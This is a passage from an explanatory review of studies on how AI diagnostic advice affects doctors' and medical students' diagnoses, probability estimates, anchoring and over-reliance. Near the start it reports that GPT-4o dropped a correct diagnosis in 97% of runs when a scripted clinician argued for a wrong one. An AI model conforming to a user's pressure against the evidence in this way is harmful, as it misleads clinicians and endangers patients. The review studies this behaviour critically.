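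After reading the incomplete list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The fall was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and varied greatly between models.

| Model | Change in how often the model's list included the correct diagnosis (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
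| GPT-5 with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

For GPT-5 without reasoning, the share of incomplete lists rose from 24.5% to 34.9%. The expert's differential had the opposite effect, raising inclusion by an average of 20.4 points, though some of that gain was copying, since the answer was in the text.

Lopez and colleagues also had the scripted clinician argue with the models. When GPT-4o had chosen the correct diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, GPT-4o abandoned the correct diagnosis in 97.0% of runs. GPT-5 with reasoning did so in only 5.6% to 7.3%. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right answer, it accepted the correction in only 26% to 28% of runs. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion would therefore prefer a different model from a doctor who wants to correct the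 software.

Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recover the accuracy they had lost to the incomplete list and keep the benefit of the expert's list. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues advise doctors to ask for the model's differential before entering their own opinion. No doctors read the output in these simulations, so the results show how the model's list changes but not how a doctor would use it.

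### Early lists rest on less information

The timing of a list also affects how much patient information the software has. *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) tested the diagnostic program Isabel in Canada with 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising physicians. Each participant worked through 16 written cases and could list as many diagnoses as they thought relevant.

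Everyone began with a differential based only on the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel, revised their list, read the rest of the case and revised it again. The late group read the rest of the case, revised their list and only then used Isabel. Nobody could use the program a second time.

| Differential that included the correct diagnosis | Isabel early | Isabel late |
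|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 12% | 11% |
| Main complaint and Isabel | 19% | |
| Full case (early group had already used Isabel) | 25% | 21% |
| Full case, then Isabel | | 30% |

The late group's final lists were more likely to contain the correct diagnosis, by five points (95% confidence interval 1 to 8, P = 0.006). The early group's final lists were longer, with 7.06 diagnoses against 6.19, but that difference did not meet Sibbald and colleagues' strict significance threshold.

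The row for the full case is a fairer measure of the early list's effect, because by then both groups had read everything and only the early group had used Isabel. The early group led by four percentage points overall, almost entirely because of the students. The correct diagnosis appeared in 24% of students' lists in the early group and 13% in the late group, compared with 27% and 25% for residents and 25% in both groups for practising physicians. So for experienced doctors, a list based on little more than the main complaint seems to have added nothing by the time they had read the whole case.

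Two differences probably explain most of the apparent conflict with the English and Greek trials, in which experienced family doctors benefited from an early list but not from a late one. The early lists in those trials always included the correct diagnosis, while Isabel generated its lists from a few words and could miss it. Kostopoulou and colleagues also scored a single final diagnosis, so a GP who accepted a late suggestion had to give up an answer already on the screen, whereas Sibbald's participants could add a suggestion to the end of a list and keep the rest.

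An older study of Isabel, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), fits this explanation. Doctors and students wrote down their diagnoses and plans, then consulted the program. They added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%) and deleted none, though they deleted important tests in 44 episodes. A list seen late seems more likely to extend a doctor's differential than to change the doctor's mind.

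### Who is responsible when they disagree

If doctors give their own diagnosis first, the result depends on what they do when the software disagrees. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu varied what doctors read about responsibility when this happened. Ninety-six physicians in China diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination. For each one, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

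The researchers randomly divided the physicians into four groups of 24. One group read that the physician bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that the physician shared it equally with the AI's developers. A "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group read nothing about responsibility.

| | Final diagnosis correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
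|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) and significantly better calibrated. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. Equal responsibility made calibration significantly worse, and accuracy also fell, but not significantly (P = 0.07). If the gap between confidence and accuracy in the equal group was due to overconfidence, those physicians were on average about 88% confident but right half the time.

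The calibration figures must compare each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy over the ten cases. In a single case, the gap is between a confidence rating and either 0 (wrong) or 1 (right), so if the figures averaged these single-case gaps, 0.040 would mean that physicians almost always knew whether they were right. A physician can therefore have a small gap between the two averages and still be confident in diagnoses that were wrong.

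The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more than the control group did, and to a similar extent, but the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group. Since their initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, the dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to change. This effect is very large for a few lines of text, and larger than that of the early lists in any of Kostopoulou's studies. It also comes from groups of 24 physicians who knew which arrangement they had. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Reminders at every disagreement might also become less effective after a few weeks in a clinic.

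All four groups gave their own diagnosis first, so the experiment can't show whether that order is better. It does suggest that a "doctor first" rule also needs to cover what happens after the doctor gives a diagnosis.

### Which order for which outcome

The best evidence favours showing the list early to improve the accuracy of the final diagnosis, provided that the doctor can still question the patient and the list is nearly always complete. Two randomised trials and a study with actors found gains of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. Sibbald's results favour a late list, based on the full case, when all the information has been collected and the aim is a differential that contains the correct diagnosis. With a language model, the two orders gave similar overall scores. Seeing the AI's output first gave better results on final diagnoses and next steps, but this advantage still needs confirmation.

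There is much less evidence on commission errors. None of these trials randomly varied both the order and whether the list was complete, so nobody has measured how much forming a diagnosis first protects doctors from being misled by a list that omits the correct one. Recording a diagnosis first is still a sensible precaution, and it lets researchers or the doctor see what the software changed.

The choice between the two orders is less strict than it appears in the trials, because the software can write its list before the doctor sees it. A program can generate the list from the patient's record and answers alone, as AI Monshin does, and hide it until the doctor has noted a first impression. The doctor's opinion then can't influence the list, and the doctor can still use the list to decide what to ask. A second list at the end could include the new findings, again without the doctor's opinion.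 The experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues came closest to the first half of this arrangement. Their weak results are a reason to test it in real consultations, where doctors can ask more than seven questions, before assuming that it combines the advantages of both orders.

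## Probabilities stated before and after AI advice

Most trials of AI lists record which diagnoses doctors name, but not how likely doctors think each one is. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years each worked through 15 cases at a Chinese teaching hospital. They stated the probability of every option just before and just after reading an AI's advice, so the researchers could compare each change in probability with the change that the AI's accuracy justified.

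### The cases and the advice

Each case had five options, exactly one of them correct. Khanna and colleagues call the options diagnoses, but the questions were about prescribing. In their example, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack has very high triglycerides, and the student must choose among five lipid-lowering drugs. The trial registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), describes the options as "five possible treatments". The experiment is therefore good evidence on how medical students revise probabilities after AI advice, but only indirect evidence on diagnosis.

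The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had correctly answered 73.4% of the 817 questions in the test bank. On ten questions from the same bank, the students averaged 61.7%. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 64 or 65. One group saw a single recommendation, such as medication B. Another saw two options with percentages, such as 70% for B and 30% for A. The other two groups saw the same two formats with a short written explanation.

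Each case had three stages:

1. The student divided 100 percentage points among the five options.
2. The student saw a score for how concentrated that answer was, and predicted how the score would change after the AI's advice.
3. The student read the advice and divided the 100 points again.

The score in the second stage is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.2 for a student who gives every option 20% and 1 for a student who gives one option 100%, so it measures certainty, whether or not the student is right.

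### Paying for honest probabilities

To discourage bluffing, Khanna and colleagues paid for the first and third answers with a quadratic scoring rule:

payment in yuan = 2 − the sum over all five options of (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the student assigned to an option, and x is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A student who puts 100% on the correct option earns 2 yuan, and one who puts 100% on a wrong option earns nothing. Giving every option 20% earns 1.20 yuan whichever option is correct.

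Suppose a student believes B has a 70% chance of being correct and E a 30% chance. Reporting this honestly earns 1.82 yuan if B is correct and 1.02 if E is, or 1.58 on average. Claiming 100% for B earns 2 yuan if B is correct and nothing if E is, or 1.40 on average. Every other dishonest answer also earns less on average.

This rule partly answers the objection by Nixon's team that a doctor who gives a dangerous disease a high probability may be reporting how bad it would be to miss it rather than how likely it is. The payment depends only on the stated probabilities and the correct answer, so a student gains nothing by inflating an option's probability out of worry. But the incentive was weak. The exaggeration in the example costs 0.18 yuan, or about 2.5 US cents, and the instructions did not include the formula, only a statement that honesty paid best.

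### How far the advice should move a belief

Suppose the man with chest pain has either coronary disease or chest wall syndrome, and his doctor puts the probability of coronary disease at 30%. An AI that is right 73.4% of the time, whichever disease the patient has, then suggests coronary disease. The likelihood ratio for that suggestion is 0.734 / 0.266, or 2.76.

- odds before: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
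- odds after: 0.429 × 2.76 = 1.18
- probability after: 1.18 / 2.18 = 54%

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how accurate the AI would have to be for the doctor's new probability to follow from Bayes' theorem. Khanna and colleagues call this the implied accuracy. If the doctor instead ends at 76%, the odds have risen by a factor of about 7.5, so the implied accuracy is 7.5 / 8.5, or 88%.

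With five options, a recommendation is stronger evidence, because an AI that errs could have picked any of four wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues assume that it is equally likely to pick each one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.734 / (0.266 / 4), or about 11, which should raise a probability of 30% to 83%. In general, with n options and a likelihood ratio L, the implied accuracy is L / (L + n − 1).

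| Accuracy that the reader attributes to the AI | New probability, two options | New probability, five options |
|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 54% | 83% |
| 79.2% | 62% | 87% |
| 88.2% | 76% | 93% |

All the figures are for a recommended option that started at 30%. The paper's illustration mistakenly describes a student who moves from 30% to 85% as treating the AI as about 85% accurate. With five options, the formula gives 77%. The 55-point increase is close to what the advice justified, though it looks excessive.

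### What the advice did and what explanations added

The next table shows the average probability students gave to the correct option. A student counts as right at first if the option they initially rated highest was correct. The starting figures appear in *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by the same team.

| | Before advice | After advice without explanation | After advice with explanation |
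|---|---|---|---|
| Student right at first, AI right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Student right at first, AI wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student wrong at first, AI wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| All students, AI right | | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students, AI wrong | | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised the probability of the correct option by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. In regressions that allow for differences between students, these changes were 6.0 and 4.4 points.

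The introduction to the earlier draft gives different figures: a gain of 4.3 points, a loss of 4.6 and a net gain of 3.2. These are inconsistent, since 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 is only about 1.9. The 4.3 is probably an error, because the regression estimates do produce a net gain of 3.2 (0.734 × 6.0 − 0.266 × 4.4) and the tables in both versions support the larger gain.

The economic estimate in the later version also needs correcting. Khanna and colleagues value explanations for everyone at $1.82 billion a year, assuming 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error. On those assumptions, a 3.3-point gain is worth about $182 billion, a hundred times as much. Neither figure is a useful estimate of savings, because clinicians can state a higher probability without avoiding an error.

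The paper focuses mainly on explanations, but the recommendation itself had a far larger effect. Students who started with the right answer lowered its probability by 44 points after a wrong recommendation without an explanation, and by 14 more with one. Students who started with a wrong answer raised the probability of the correct one by 66 points after a correct recommendation, and by 14 more with an explanation. The averages imply that the probability of the correct option rose from a little under 50% before the advice to 68% after unexplained advice and 71% after explained advice. The advice therefore helped overall, even though it sharply reduced some students' confidence in correct answers.

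The same arithmetic suggests that about 60% of students were right at first on the questions GPT-4o got right, and only about 30% on those it got wrong. As in Harada's trial, people also did worse on the cases the software got wrong. This limits the damage from wrong advice, because fewer students have a correct answer to abandon.

### Treating the AI as more accurate than it was

When GPT-4o was right, students who read an explanation changed their probabilities as if it were 88.2% accurate, and when it was wrong, as if it were 79.2% accurate. Its actual accuracy was 73%. Without an explanation, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so explanations account for only three or four percentage points of the excess.

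Students couldn't know which recommendations were correct, yet they gave the correct ones more weight. Some may have recognised the right answer once they saw it recommended, which their initial probabilities would not have reflected.

In the second stage, before seeing the advice, students predicted that it would close about three-quarters to four-fifths of the gap between their current certainty and complete certainty. But for a student with no idea of the answer, advice that is 73.4% accurate should close only about 45% of the gap on average.

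Some of this apparent over-reliance could be reasonable. Students were told only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so a student who assumed 80% would count as over-reliant despite having read the instructions correctly. Students were also told that they would see the correct answer after each case. About one in five would have seen the AI make five correct recommendations in a row at the start, which would have given them some reason to think it was more accurate than it was.

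The calculation could also hide over-reliance because it assumes that GPT-4o's wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, which they presumably were not. If GPT-4o tended to choose the same wrong drug that students would choose, its recommendation of that drug was weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and students should have changed their probabilities less.

A more basic problem with reading implied accuracy as an opinion about the AI is that people may not update in a Bayesian way at all. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed photographs of faces to 377 people in the United States. DGP stands for "data-generating process", which here means the unknown way the AI reaches its recommendation. Participants stated the probability that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "over 21" or "under 21", and could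 then revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of probabilities.

Under Bayes' theorem, a recommendation of fixed accuracy should move undecided people most. At 73.4% accuracy, it should move someone from 50% to 73%, but from 5% to only 13%. Instead, participants moved furthest when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, and moved less when they had been in the middle. Those who were more than about 62% sure that the person was over 21 hardly moved when the AI agreed. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was. Two models that don't use Bayes' theorem fitted the averages better than one that does.

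One person can therefore have a high implied accuracy in one case and a low one in the next without changing their mind about the AI. The measure still fairly describes how much an answer moved compared with how much it should have. But it summarizes answers from many starting points, and if medical students behave like these participants, the excess movement will be largest when the AI contradicts a confident student. Results also differ between groups of users. Kovach and colleagues cite work that applied a similar Bayesian model to radiologists, who gave AI too little weight.

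This pattern also weakens another of Khanna's conclusions, that explanations impair students' ability to tell good advice from bad. The conclusion relies on a measure of total belief change, which runs from 0 to 1.41. Without explanations, students' beliefs changed by an average of 0.68 when the AI was wrong and 0.47 when it was right. Khanna and colleagues argue that good judges would change more in response to correct advice. But wrong advice contradicted the students more often, and contradiction produces a bigger change than agreement. Explanations increased the change by 0.084 for wrong advice and by only 0.030 for correct advice, which is better evidence for the conclusion, although this difference may also partly reflect how often students already agreed with the AI.

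### Whether explanations mislead experienced doctors

In another randomised trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues tested 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Wrong advice did harm in both trials, and their different results for correct advice may come from this trial's smaller sample.

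Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared members of the public with primary care physicians. A language model's explanations made the public more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The experienced physicians benefited in both situations, so Khanna's results for students may overstate the risk to practising doctors.

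Xu and colleagues found, though, that both groups did worse with wrong AI suggestions when they saw the suggestion first. Khanna's students always stated their own probabilities before reading the advice. Wrong advice might have influenced them even more if they had read it first.

### One recommendation or two percentages

Students who saw a single recommendation ended with more extreme probabilities than those who saw two options with percentages.

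| | Single recommendation | Two options with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the correct option** | | |
| AI right, no explanation | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| AI right, explanation | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| AI wrong, no explanation | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| AI wrong, explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| **Implied accuracy** | | |
| AI right, no explanation | 90.2% | 77.7% |
| AI right, explanation | 94.5% | 81.9% |
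| AI wrong, no explanation | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AI wrong, explanation | 78.6% | 79.7% |

Without explanations, students scored about 3 points lower with the percentages than with the single recommendation when the AI was right, and about 8 points higher when it was wrong. Because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, overall scores were almost equal, at 68.1% with the single recommendation and 67.7% with the percentages.

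Single answers raised the probability students gave to the AI's first choice more than percentages did, but the total change across all five options did not differ significantly between the formats. Students who saw percentages seem to have spread a similar amount of change over more options, as one would expect when the advice names two.

The two formats don't carry quite the same information, although Khanna and colleagues treat them as if they do. A second option can be correct when the first is wrong, which may explain part of the 8-point benefit. The percentages were poor guides to accuracy. In the roughly half of cases where GPT-4o's confidence passed the researchers' threshold, it was right 74.4% of the time, hardly better than its overall rate, so a student who trusted higher percentages more would have gained almost nothing.

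The paper's most surprising claim is that explanations do more harm when the advice includes percentages. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered the probability students gave the correct option by 6.6 points if they saw percentages and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive story removes the doubt raised by the percentages. That's plausible, but the 3.5-point gap between the two effects has a standard error of about 3.2 points, based on the published standard errors. Among students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation, the probability had also already fallen to 10.4%, so there was less room for an explanation to lower it further.

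### The options the AI did not name

This experiment comes closer than the earlier trials to measuring what happens to possibilities that the AI leaves out, because students gave every option a probability both before and after the AI advice. But all five options stayed on the screen, so students could not forget the ones the AI didn't name. They also knew that one of the five was correct, and there was no "none of the above" option. A doctor has no such reminder of pulmonary embolism when it is missing from the AI's list or from their own differential.

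The percentages in Khanna's example also add up to 100%. Taken literally, 70% for one drug and 30% for another leaves 0% for the other three, so a student who thought any of those three might be correct had to disagree with the displayed percentages.

The published results can't show whether students neglected the unnamed options, even those on the screen. After a single recommendation, Bayes' theorem lowers every unnamed option by the same proportion, which depends on how likely the recommended option seemed beforehand. Suppose a student gave the correct option 79.9% and then saw a wrong recommendation. The correct option should fall to 53% if the student had divided the other 20.1% equally among the four wrong options, but to 26% if the student had put all of it on the recommended option.

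Without an explanation, the actual average was 35.7%, between those two values, though the comparison is rough because this average mixes both advice formats. It could reflect serious neglect of a correct but unnamed option, or a reasonable response to advice that confirmed the student's second choice. With an explanation, the average was 21.3%, below both values, which is harder to defend.

Khanna and colleagues have the data to settle this, since they recorded all five probabilities. They report changes in the total and in the probabilities of the correct and recommended options, but not in those of the wrong options that the AI did not name. If those probabilities fell by more than Bayes' theorem requires, that would be the effect support theory predicts, at least for diagnoses listed on the answer sheet. Measuring how much clinicians neglect unlisted diseases would require a different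 answer sheet.

### Numbers that act as anchors

A percentage from an AI is evidence if the AI is accurate, but numbers can also shift estimates without being evidence of anything. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (2007), by Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, demonstrates this most clearly with doctors. It is the original report of the pulmonary embolism experiment that Newman and Kohn describe. The Iowa physicians' estimates averaged 23% after the 1% anchor and 53% after the 90% anchor.

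The anchor contained no information about the patient, so the whole 30-point gap is error. Brewer and colleagues also tried to make some of the physicians more careful by telling them that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and asking them to justify their answers in writing. This made no difference, with averages of 21% and 54% for these physicians and 24% and 53% for the rest.

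With an AI's number, it is harder to say how much movement is too much. Researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. That is sensible if the doctor and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, but GPs who assessed cancer risk with AI help gave it about 0.54.

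Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on display. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence increased under time pressure. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% cut-off for DNA testing moved to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate.

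Rosbach and colleagues describe the shift as a moderate anchoring effect, but their design can't separate anchoring from reasonable use of advice. It may also exaggerate both, because no experts repeated the task without AI. An expert's two estimates of the same image will differ even without advice, and both will tend to be near the true value. The AI's estimate is usually near it too, so the statistical model would attribute some influence to the AI even if the expert ignored it. Because repeated estimates vary, some of the 7% would probably have crossed the cut-off on a second look without AI.

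A tumour cell percentage also measures something visible, not the probability of a disease. Brewer's experiment shows that a meaningless number can substantially change a doctor's probability estimate, and Rosbach's shows that experts shift their estimates towards an AI's number. To find out how much displaying "70% pneumonia" changes doctors' estimates beyond the effect of the information it contains, researchers would need to vary the percentage while keeping the recommendation and the AI's known accuracy the same.

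### From a changed probability to a changed treatment

A distorted probability harms a patient only if it changes what the doctor does, and in Brewer's experiment it apparently didn't. The physicians chose their next steps from a list, and the researchers scored each physician's most aggressive choice as 1 (waiting), 2 (testing), or 3 (hospital admission or drug treatment). The correlation between the anchor and this score was practically zero (−0.01).

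This is surprising because physicians who gave higher probabilities chose more aggressive treatment, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation between the anchor and the probability was 0.51. If probabilities raised by the anchor had affected treatment in the usual way, the correlation between the anchor and treatment should have been about 0.51 × 0.33, or 0.17. With roughly 174 physicians, the experiment was just large enough to make a correlation that size unlikely, but not to rule out a smaller effect.

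Brewer and colleagues found the same effect in a companion experiment, in which they asked HIV-positive patients to imagine that a condom had broken during sex with an uninfected partner. Patients who first considered a 1% chance of infection estimated the partner's risk at 43%, and those who first considered 90% estimated it at 64%, but the two groups recommended similar steps for the partner.

Brewer and colleagues favour the explanation that anchors change how people use the scale. After thinking about 90%, a physician may write 50% and still feel that the risk is fairly low, because 50% is so far below 90%. The anchor would then raise the stated probability without making the physician feel that the risk is greater. The journal's editor proposed instead that anxious physicians both give higher probabilities and treat more aggressively, so the correlation between the two does not mean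 that one causes the other.

Decision thresholds offer a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a change in how physicians feel. A physician who orders a lung scan whenever the chance of an embolism exceeds 10% will order one at both 23% and 53%. Of the 174 physicians whose plans the researchers scored, 112 chose testing as their most aggressive step, which is consistent with a case where testing makes sense over a wide range of probabilities. A case close to a threshold might have produced a different result.

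AI advice may not be as harmless as an irrelevant anchor, which gives a doctor no new reason to act. A list can bring up a disease that calls for its own test. Naming four more diagnoses, for example, made students more likely to recommend a CT scan. A recommendation can also lead a doctor to replace one plan with another. In Khanna, the options were themselves treatments. After students received wrong advice with an explanation, their average certainty score was 0.886, equivalent to about 94% on one drug and 6% on another. Because they were so certain, the fall in their average probability for the correct drug from 80% to 21% means that most of them must have switched to another drug.

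## One diagnosis, a list of five or step-by-step reasoning

A language model can respond to a case with one diagnosis, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared the three formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. A list of five diagnoses barely improved it, and radiologists who saw the list usually gave its first diagnosis even when that was wrong. The researchers suspect that a list looks complete and so narrows what doctors consider. The experiment is a weak test of that idea because the quality of the model's answers also differed between formats.

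### Three formats for the same 20 patients

The radiologists had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few sentences of history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis with no options to choose from. The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or to see advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. GPT-4 had been given the text and images and told to diagnose the patient, to list and explain several diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

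The journal article dates the experiment to November and December 2025. The team's preprint, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, reported the same results in March 2025, so the experiment must have taken place before then.

| | Single answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
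| Average length of the advice (words) | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Cases where the model's only or first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Radiologist matched the model when it was right | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Radiologist matched the model when it was wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

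Most cells in the last two rows have two figures because Spitzer and colleagues separated outputs with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. A match with the list means the radiologist gave its first diagnosis.

Step-by-step reasoning led to about one more correct diagnosis for every eight patients than using no AI did. It beat the list by 9.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 16.3) and the single answer by 7.2 (0.3 to 14.2). The difference between the single answer and the list was 2.5 points, which is too small to detect with groups of this size.

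According to the article, adjusting for experience and computer skills reduces the lead over the list to 3.9 points, which is not significant. This is probably a labelling mistake, because the adjusted estimates (15.1, 7.0 and 3.9) look like the gains of the three AI groups over no AI, in the same order as the original 12.2, 5.0 and 2.5. In another analysis, the list group is 4.8 points below the group without AI, but that analysis adjusts for the length of the advice, which depends on the format, so it is hard to say what the adjusted difference measures.

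### Better answers in one format than in another

One case was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed eye that had been blind for several years. She had a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. The correct diagnosis was melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 named it in the step-by-step output and suggested it as a possible source of the cancer in the single answer. Its list of five omitted melanoma and gave metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour (a type of inflammation), orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. Radiologists who saw the list therefore had worse information about this patient, apart from any effect of the format itself.

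Across all 20 cases, the first diagnosis on the list was right in 13, and the step-by-step output was right in 16. The correct diagnosis was second on the list in three more cases and missing from it in the remaining four.

The difference between 13 and 16 could easily be luck. GPT-4 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs, so a second attempt might have produced a better list. In the melanoma case, the step-by-step output also began with the diagnosis and gave the reasons afterwards. GPT-4 wrote one word at a time, so those reasons can't have helped it find the diagnosis.

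Spitzer and colleagues checked whether the model's accuracy explained their result by analyzing only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The list was no longer at a disadvantage in these cases. Radiologists were correct 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the single answer and 77.6% without AI.

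The percentages fit a subset of eight cases, in which the list group would have given 230 correct answers out of 240. GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight. Radiologists with the list usually repeated its mistakes, so even one mistake would probably have led to more than ten wrong answers. The check therefore shows that a list works as well as step-by-step reasoning when the model is right, but not whether a list makes a wrong diagnosis harder to reject.

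The whole 9.7-point gap must come from the other 12 cases, where it is about 17 points. If GPT-4 was right in all eight shared cases, its step-by-step output was right in eight of the other 12 and the first entry on its list in five, a 25-point difference in accuracy. That is large enough to explain the difference between the two groups of radiologists, though it doesn't rule out an additional effect of the format.

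A regression that adjusts for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favours step-by-step reasoning over the list, with an odds ratio of about 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.0). But unless it specifies otherwise, the article counts a list as correct if the right diagnosis is anywhere on it. By that standard, the list and the step-by-step output were each correct in 16 of 20 cases. If the regression used the same standard, it did not account for the three cases where the list put a wrong diagnosis first and the right one second.

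### Did the list seem complete?

Spitzer and colleagues explain the poor results with the list by arguing that reading the model's reasoning helps radiologists notice its mistakes, while seeing five named diagnoses gives them an "illusion of completeness" that discourages them from thinking of others. They cite the fault tree experiments as evidence for this illusion and add that five diagnoses should create a stronger one than fewer would. Those experiments show that people neglect missing branches, but not that people are less likely to notice gaps in a longer list than in a shorter one.

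The experiment did not measure the illusion, because nobody asked the radiologists how complete the list seemed, which other diagnoses they had considered or how likely they thought it was that the answer was not on the list. The main evidence for it is the high rate at which they matched a wrong first diagnosis. That isn't quite what the illusion would produce, since someone who believes the answer must be one of five still has to choose among them. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

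An illusion of completeness could have led radiologists to miss the right diagnosis only in the other four cases, where the list omitted it. Comparing those four with the three where the list included it would be a simple first test, and the researchers have published the data. If radiologists followed the first entry just as often when the right diagnosis was second, the problem would be too much trust in the ranking, not neglect of unlisted diseases. Spitzer and colleagues report similar results when they count a match with any of the five entries, but it is easier to match one of five diagnoses than a single one.

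The wording of the list may give clinicians another reason to trust the first entry. In the melanoma case, GPT-4 labelled metastatic carcinoma "Best Fit" and then explained why each of the other four diagnoses was less likely. Such a list works much like a single recommendation with four rejected alternatives. LeBlanc's students hardly lost confidence in a leading answer when the alternatives were implausible, and alternatives that the model describes as less likely may have just as little effect.

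In the article's methods and example, every entry in the list comes with a short reason, and the lists were slightly longer on average than the step-by-step outputs. The article's discussion nevertheless describes the list as a set of options "without explicit justification", and *Medical diagnoses* (2026), LMU University Hospital's press release about the study, warns against "unelaborated lists". The experiment didn't test a list of five diagnoses without reasons, so it can't show what effect one would have.

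There is little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice mistakes, either. They matched wrong advice about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it was a single answer. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through an incorrect step-by-step explanation, they followed it in 94.0% of cases, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. If they were checking the reasoning, they should have been less willing to follow a flawed explanation, unless they already knew the answer.

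The list differs greatly from the other two formats. If the difference is real, it contradicts support theory's prediction that naming plausible alternatives makes people less attached to the leading diagnosis. But the comparison is based on only seven wrong first diagnoses on the lists, five wrong single answers and four wrong step-by-step answers. Adding more radiologists would not have helped much, because they would all have seen the same few mistakes.

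### What a match with a wrong diagnosis shows

Adherence, the rate at which clinicians' diagnoses match the software's, can make wrong advice look more harmful than it was. Suppose the software wrongly suggests coronary disease for the man with chest pain, and eight of ten doctors diagnose coronary disease. If seven of them would have made that diagnosis without the software, adherence is 80%, but the suggestion changed only one doctor's diagnosis.

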